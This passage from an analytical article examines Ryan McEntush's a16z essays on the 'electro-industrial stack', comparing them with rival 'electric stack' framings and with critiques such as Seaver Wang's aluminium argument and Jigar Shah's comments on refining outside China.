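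DJI moved in the opposite direction, from drones to cars. Its automotive unit, now an independent company called Zhuoyu, supplies camera-based driver assistance to Volkswagen and other carmakers, and DroneDJ (2024) reports that BYD has bought a stake. Drones and cars both have to recognise obstacles and plan a path around them, so the move seems to support McEntush, but DJI also brought in a great deal of expertise from the car industry. Meng and Luo (2025) report in *大疆机器人基因解析* that the unit grew from fewer than 10 people in 2016 to more than 1,000 by late 2021, and that 90% of its engineers came from established carmakers and their suppliers.

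McEntush doesn't mention companies that tried to move from one electric product to another and failed. Dyson makes its own motors and has made battery-powered appliances for years, but it cancelled its electric car in 2019 because it saw no way to make the car commercially viable. Apple, whose iPhone is the model for his second essay, gave up on its car in 2024 after about a decade of work. Because his essays include only successes, readers can't tell from them how often such moves work.

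The evidence supports a weaker version of the claim that mastering one electric product helps a company make others. Companies can reuse cheap components, production methods and some software across many products, but they often have to relearn subsystem design when the power, voltage or safety requirements change. McEntush partly concedes this when he calls a sealed, vibration-tolerant drone motor "its own craft". If so, rebuilding the American drone-motor industry would not by itself produce good car inverters, and the country would need specialists in both.

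He also makes an exception for engines that burn fuel. Aircraft still depend on turbines that electric systems can't easily replace, and he notes that more countries can build nuclear reactors than top-tier gas turbines. Rockets need chemical propulsion because nothing electric gives enough thrust for its weight. American companies lead in both fields, but McEntush thinks that lead protects them less than it used to, because the equipment around the engine is becoming electric. SpaceX's Starship rocket, for instance, carries Tesla batteries and hundreds of kilowatts of power electronics.

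### a16z's interest in the argument

McEntush ends his first essay with ten American companies that he says can't succeed without the stack. a16z had invested in at least seven of them by August 2025: the weapons maker Anduril, SpaceX, Base Power, the unmanned-boat builder Saronic, the satellite maker Apex, the nuclear company Radiant and the satellite-communications company Northwood. McEntush labels only Base Power as a portfolio company. He also writes that a16z has been "backing this future for years", so the firm's general interest is clear, but readers who don't know its investments can't tell how many of the ten companies it has backed.

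The overlap extends to his recommendations. *Andreessen Horowitz raises $1.1B AI infrastructure fund for chips, robots and more* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that a16z backed Heron Power in 2025. Heron makes solid-state transformers with silicon-carbide chips, the technology McEntush recommends for the grid, though his essay doesn't mention the company.

On 28 August 2026, a16z announced the $1.1 billion Machine Age Fund. The fund will invest in chips, memory, networking and storage, and in complete systems such as data centres, robots and home AI appliances. a16z argues that hardware suppliers are used to growing by 20% to 30% a year at most, while demand from AI requires triple-digit growth. It also says hardware start-ups now make up more than 20% of the deals it sees, up from a small share.

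The new a16z fund covers only part of McEntush's stack. It concentrates on compute and the equipment around it, and a16z's announcement doesn't mention mines, car batteries or drone motors. Some of those could fit the firm's $1.18 billion American Dynamism fund, announced in January 2026, but The Next Web's *a16z has raised $1.1bn to invest in the physical layer of AI* says the firm hasn't made clear how the new fund relates to the earlier ones.

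The financial interest of a16z is a better reason to be wary of McEntush's choice of evidence than to reject his argument. Anyone can check his figures against independent data, and a16z may have invested because it already believed the argument. But he names few failures alongside the promising companies and successful crossovers, and the government purchases and subsidies he recommends could raise the value of a16z's holdings. His warning about protecting incumbents is sensible, but it also suits a firm that funds their challengers. And a16z can profit by selling its shares at a high price even if American factories never match Chinese ones on cost.

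## How did readers and critics receive the essay?

Most commentators welcomed McEntush's essay, and several had made a similar argument before he published it. The economics blogger Noah Smith wrote in 2024 that the world was moving from burning fuel to using electricity directly. In another post, he credited this shift to the lithium-ion battery, the rare-earth motor and power electronics. He recalls in Noahpinion's *America must embrace the Electric Age, or fall behind* (2026) that these inventions took away most of the advantages engines had in cars, drones and household appliances.

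Smith describes two other forerunners in Noahpinion's *Why every country needs to master the Electric Tech Stack* (2025). In May 2025 the energy analysts Daan Walter, Sam Butler-Sloss and Kingsmill Bond argued that Western countries had been slow to adopt electric technology because they saw it as climate policy. The analysts thought it mattered at least as much for defence, manufacturing and cheap power. Sam D'Amico, who founded the appliance company Impulse Labs, told Smith in an interview that cars, televisions and stoves once needed separate suppliers and production methods, but electric products can increasingly share them. McEntush's argument about BYD relies on the same idea.

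### How do the rival versions differ?

The day after McEntush's essay appeared, McCormick and D'Amico (2025) published *The Electric Slide*, a 40,000-word history of what they call the Electric Stack. Packy McCormick, who writes the newsletter Not Boring, praised McEntush's essay, but he and D'Amico had already spent a month on theirs.

In September 2025, the energy think tank Ember published a report on the "electrotech revolution", using a different term from McEntush's. The energy journalist David Roberts uses both "electrotech" and "electric stack", as in Roberts (2026), *Building our piece of the electric stack*. Stephen Lacey, the host of Latitude Media's late 2025 podcast *The AI race is really an electro-industrial race led by China*, treated all these names as labels for one system. However, the people who use them draw the system's boundaries differently.

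| Name | User | What it includes | Where minerals fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric Tech Stack | Smith | Batteries, motors and power electronics; he treats chips as a separate priority | Countries must secure them, but they are outside the stack |
| Electric Stack | McCormick and D'Amico | Batteries, magnets and motors, power electronics, small processors | Only magnets are inside |
| Electrotech | Roberts | Batteries, motors, power electronics, chips | Outside |
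| Electric stack | Latitude Media | Mining, refining, manufacturing and the grid | Inside |
| Electro-industrial stack | McEntush | Minerals, batteries, power electronics, motors, compute, software | A separate layer |

McEntush adds minerals and also calls for much better chips than Smith does. Smith's drone uses "trailing-edge" chips, which are cheap and come from older factories, and the compute layer in *The Electric Slide* consists of microcontrollers and similar small processors. McEntush's compute layer centres on Nvidia's best AI chips, so a blockade of Taiwan would do more damage to the AI-directed machines he envisions than to Smith's drones.

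The two August essays also disagree about AI. McEntush expects AI to make electric machines more productive, while McCormick and D'Amico think America overrates AI and underrates electrification. Their argument is based on complements, goods that people use together. If printers become cheaper, people buy more ink, so ink companies gain. Likewise, they argue, a country that makes the world's electric machines gains when AI becomes cheap, and they think this is why Chinese companies release AI models that anyone can download. They also mention a simpler explanation, that companies without the best chips give models away to win users. Their account of China's motives is speculative, because they give no direct evidence for it.

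McCormick and D'Amico's *The Electric Slide* is more useful on costs because it supplies the trends that McEntush leaves out. It reports that prices have fallen by 98.7% for battery packs since 1991 and by 99.5% for industrial inverters since the late 1980s. Averaging four components equally, McCormick and D'Amico find that costs fell by 12.6% a year from 1990. Over 34 years, that leaves about 1% of the original cost (0.874³⁴).

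The average needs careful interpretation because no product's cost is split equally among the four parts. They suggest that batteries might make up 60% of the cost of a Tesla Model 3's components, while compute might make up 40% for a DJI drone. They also say the cost of motors fell 98.8%, from $204 to $5 per kilowatt, but those prices imply a fall of 97.5%. The error is too small to affect the general trend.

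### Who took up McEntush's version?

Smith quoted McEntush at length in September 2025 and credited him with a point Smith had missed, that electric products connect to software more easily than combustion engines or analogue machines do. Smith's own argument focused more on the military. He cited an estimate from IFRI, a French think tank, that drones caused 60–70% of losses in the Ukraine war by 2025. He reasoned that because drones are easy to assemble, the real contest is over their parts and materials. He concluded that governments no longer have to guess which industries to support.

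Smith also repeated McEntush's unconfirmed figure for BYD's share of DJI's drones, and McCormick and D'Amico wrote that BYD makes much of the world's drones. An uncertain figure can start to look well established when several popular essays repeat versions of it.

Val Moon brought the idea to a security audience in SC Media's *The Electric Tech Stack*. Moon runs the Institute for Critical Infrastructure Technology and was formerly chief strategy officer at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. She credits Smith with popularising the stack and McEntush with the broader version. Her remedies are close to McEntush's. She proposes long defence contracts for drones and their parts, and loan guarantees, offtake agreements and price floors for refining. She also wants public money to depend on measurable progress in yield, output and domestic sourcing, so the government could stop paying companies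 that fall behind.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from the same number of independent writers, because many of them draw on D'Amico. He explained the manufacturing argument to Smith, co-wrote *The Electric Slide* and was Roberts's guest in October 2026. He also sells a product based on the idea, an induction cooktop with a built-in battery that charges from an ordinary American socket at less than 2 kilowatts and can give a burner up to 10 kilowatts. Smith discloses at the end of his September post that he has invested in D'Amico's company.

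### The case for aluminium

The most detailed criticism is *The Aluminum Tech Stack* (2026), published in Breakthrough Journal. The Breakthrough Institute, the environmental think tank behind the journal, lists Seaver Wang as the author in its *Articles about Industrial Policy*. Wang argues that McEntush, Smith and others wrongly assume that demand for batteries and drones will lead to production of the metals and chemicals inside them. He thinks the metal and chemical industries need their own industrial policy, and that a country without these industries will struggle to make the finished products competitively.

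His first reason is that software does little for raw materials. A software update can't improve an aluminium ingot, and gallium doesn't get cheaper as producers gain experience, the way the chips containing it do. He also doubts that AI will help much with separating rare earths, because the methods depend on unwritten know-how and protected intellectual property, and China restricts the export of technical secrets.

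Wang also argues that some profitable production steps depend on unprofitable ones nearby. The alloy powder in rare-earth magnets can catch fire on contact with air or water, which makes it risky to move far, so magnet factories sit close to the refineries that make the metal. Those refineries earn little or no profit. A country that subsidises only the magnet factory may have nowhere to get the powder.

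Aluminium is his main example. A refinery turns the ore, bauxite, into alumina, which is aluminium oxide. A smelter dissolves the alumina in molten salt and passes a huge electric current through it. The oxygen combines with the carbon of one electrode, the anode, and gradually consumes it:

2 Al₂O₃ + 3 C → 4 Al + 3 CO₂

Wang argues that the size of China's aluminium industry gave the country skills and materials that it later used for electric technology. China's output passed 15 million tonnes a year in 2010, four times that of Russia, the next-largest producer. Making a tonne of aluminium uses up at least a third of a tonne of carbon, so the reaction alone would take 5 million tonnes of carbon a year. Wang puts the actual need at 6 to 7 million tonnes of anodes.

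| Part of China's aluminium industry | Its use in electric technology |
|---|---|
| Carbon-anode plants | Similar methods make synthetic graphite, which has about 80% of the battery-anode market |
| Alumina refineries, with 62% of world production | They recover gallium, an ingredient of advanced chips and power electronics |
| Electrolysis | Rare-earth refiners adapted techniques from aluminium smelters |
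| Power plants and grid connections for smelters | Engineers gained experience that helped them build polysilicon plants for solar panels and chips |
| The metal | An electric car's battery contains 30–50 kg in its current collectors alone |

The connection with gallium is especially direct because gallium is a by-product of alumina refining, and Chinese rules require alumina plants to extract it. Around 2012, Chalco, the state-owned aluminium company, was the world's largest gallium producer.

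All these materials also need cheap electricity. Synthetic graphite takes slightly more electricity per tonne than aluminium, and polysilicon takes more than five times as much. Electricity makes up 40% of the cost of refining polysilicon by the usual method. China relied mainly on coal and hydropower, and Wang says it often dominated production of these materials by 2015, before wind and solar supplied much of its electricity. He concludes that no country has yet shown how to build such industries with clean power alone.

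Wang admits that calling aluminium the foundation of the stack is probably "a little absurd", and the example is weaker evidence than it first appears. Russia and Canada were the next-largest producers in 2010, but neither went on to dominate batteries. South Korea smelts almost no aluminium from ore, yet it has three of the world's ten largest suppliers of electric-car batteries. Making smelter anodes also overlaps only partly with making battery graphite. Both start with petroleum coke, but anodes only need baking. To make battery graphite, anode makers still had to master heating the material to nearly 3,000°C so that its carbon atoms line up.

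His broader point, that heavy industries share skills, by-products and power supplies, doesn't depend on aluminium being essential. Rhodium Group's *Minerals, Metals, and Megawatts* describes a similar pattern in China, where power-intensive industries become more efficient as investment grows in their suppliers and customers. It adds that local governments had incentives to invest heavily and that state-owned firms could borrow cheaply. Those advantages would be hard for an American company to copy, even with very good software.

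### Is the criticism fair to McEntush?

Wang is partly unfair to McEntush. The essay treats minerals as a separate layer of the stack and proposes public support for refining, so McEntush doesn't expect refineries to appear by themselves. Wang also mocks the idea of testing ingots in simulation and updating them over the air, but McEntush wrote those words about electric machines.

The doubts about AI are more relevant, because McEntush does want mining and refining companies to run on AI and live data. He and the critic may be thinking of different gains. Sensors and software could help an existing refinery waste less ore or energy, even if a new company can't learn from them how to separate rare earths.

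The essay has a clearer gap on gallium, which McEntush lists among the new chokepoints without mentioning aluminium or alumina. Most gallium comes from alumina refineries, so a new mining company can't simply open a gallium mine, even with excellent software. The United States would need a refinery to recover it from, or a supply from an ally that has one. A list of critical minerals can easily miss this dependence because the industry that produces the scarce material isn't on the list.

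Wang's best criticism of the essay is that it sets electricity aside. McEntush notes that China's grid is twice as large as America's and says the stack will need far more generation, but adds that this is "not the focus here". That is a serious omission in a plan to refine metals at home, because the price of power largely decides whether some refineries can compete, though it might be reasonable in an essay about finished machines. The criticism applies even more strongly to McEntush's second essay, since it shifts emphasis from raw materials to subsystems.

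### Will buyers pay more to avoid China?

Jigar Shah, who used to run the US Energy Department's loan programme, was more optimistic about refining on the Latitude Media podcast. He estimated that $200 million of rare earths go into $500 billion of finished goods. If manufacturers paid four times as much, the extra $600 million would add only 0.12% to the value of those goods. On these figures, refining outside China is unprofitable because buyers choose the cheapest supplier, even though they could easily afford a more expensive one.

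Getting them to do so is harder. Shah said that GM and Tesla had refused to buy graphite from a Louisiana plant that his office had supported with a loan, and that companies kept buying from China unless American minerals were 10% cheaper. He thinks tariffs and China's export controls have since frightened carmakers into signing domestic contracts. This supports McEntush's emphasis on offtake agreements, which Wang gives little attention.

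But guaranteed purchases don't give a company know-how. Shah also said that potential customers had complained to the Defense Department about the quality of MP Materials' processing and magnets. His account is second-hand, but it describes the kind of trouble Wang would expect. Katherine Hamilton, another host, quoted a motor manufacturer who thought a full supply chain would take a couple of decades to build, while Shah expected only a few painful years.

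Shah mainly objected to how people praise China as an "electrostate", a country whose power rests on electric technology as a petrostate's rests on oil. He said admirers ignore stolen technology, human rights abuses and subsidies that wreck industries elsewhere. For example, he claimed that 30 Chinese companies were copying Sila Nano, an American battery-materials firm, using free land, buildings and equipment, and loans at 2% interest. Lacey agreed that enthusiasts risk romanticising China's model, which has also produced waste and overcapacity.

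Shah went too far when he said that all of China's electric technology was stolen, because American owners sold some of it. *The Electric Slide* recounts that GM sold its magnet business, Magnequench, to China for $70 million, and that the Chinese company Wanxiang bought the bankrupt American battery maker A123 for $257 million. But Shah's complaint about subsidies matters for McEntush's plan. If Chinese prices are low because of subsidies as well as skill, an equally skilled American factory could still be unable to match them, and McEntush says little about how long the government should cover the difference in price.

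Shah also questioned whether China has already won. He guessed that, depending on the industry, China's current factories have about 20% of the production capacity needed in 2040, which leaves room for other countries. He added that the United States relies on oil and gas partly because it has plenty of both, while China has a stronger reason to electrify.

### Did the name catch on?

Marcellus, an Indian investment company, recommended McEntush's essay to its readers. The essay's term "electro-industrial stack" has spread beyond his firm, a16z, but has not replaced other names for the stack. Blaze Media's *China rules the resources we need to build the future. Now what?* attributes the term to "some industry leaders" and calls it "anodyne and technical". a16z has kept using the term to introduce McEntush's later work. Wang calls the essay widely read but mostly writes "electrotech".

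Smith's choice of term is probably the best sign that the essay's influence was limited. In early 2026 he recommended McEntush's second essay and quoted a passage containing "electro-industrial stack", but still wrote "Electric Tech Stack" himself. Roberts used "electric stack" and "electrotech" when he introduced his interview with D'Amico on 23 October 2026. He presented the argument that China has made the smarter bet as the thesis of *The Electric Slide*, and his reading list for the episode includes that essay but not McEntush's.
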